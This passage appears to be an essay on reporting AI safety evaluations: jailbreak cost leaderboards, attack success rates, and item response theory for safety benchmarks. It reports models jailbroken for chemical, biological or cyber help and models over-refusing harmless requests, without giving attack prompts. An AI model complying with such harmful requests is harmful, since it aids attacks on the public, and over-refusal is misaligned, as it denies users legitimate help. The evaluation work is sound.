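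FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They didn't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though this doesn't prove that those models can't be broken. The cost is still useful to a developer deciding whether a safeguard would stop an amateur or only slow down a well-funded group.

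### The case for one number

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that most buyers can't study results for dozens of models under every attack. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help buyers choose, and its launch charts cover 56 models. A common score also makes it harder for developers to report only the tests their models do well on. If the score also measures how models respond to harmless requests, a model can't reach the top by refusing everything.

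A single score is often enough to identify very large differences between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of them, every proprietary frontier model on less than 16%, and the two best on less than 1%. A buyer can use these averages to rule out the weakest model, but they don't show which of the two best would resist a determined attacker longer. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure and recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model provided.

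A useful breakdown doesn't have to be long. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates a hidden trait from the pattern of answers to individual questions. A common version with one trait is

P(model passes the question) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

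where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates models with different levels. In their analysis, three traits explained most of the differences between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score.

These findings support reporting a few scores instead of one, but scores on three traits might not reveal a weakness to a particular jailbreak. The method identifies patterns shared across many questions and models, whereas the attack that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B is an exception to that model's usual behaviour. A short test chosen to reproduce the average could easily leave out that attack.

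Publishers could keep the single score and print a few other figures beside it. For harmful requests, readers need the refusal rate on direct requests and the ASR for each family of attacks, with the number of attempts. Results for each type of harm would show whether a good average includes a few dangerous failures. The share of harmless requests answered would show over-refusal, and a separate count of incoherent replies would show when a model had broken down instead of refusing. Where possible, publishers should also test with and without external filters. Even one extra column, for the highest ASR, would help. For GPT-OSS-120B, it would put 82% next to the mean of 9%.
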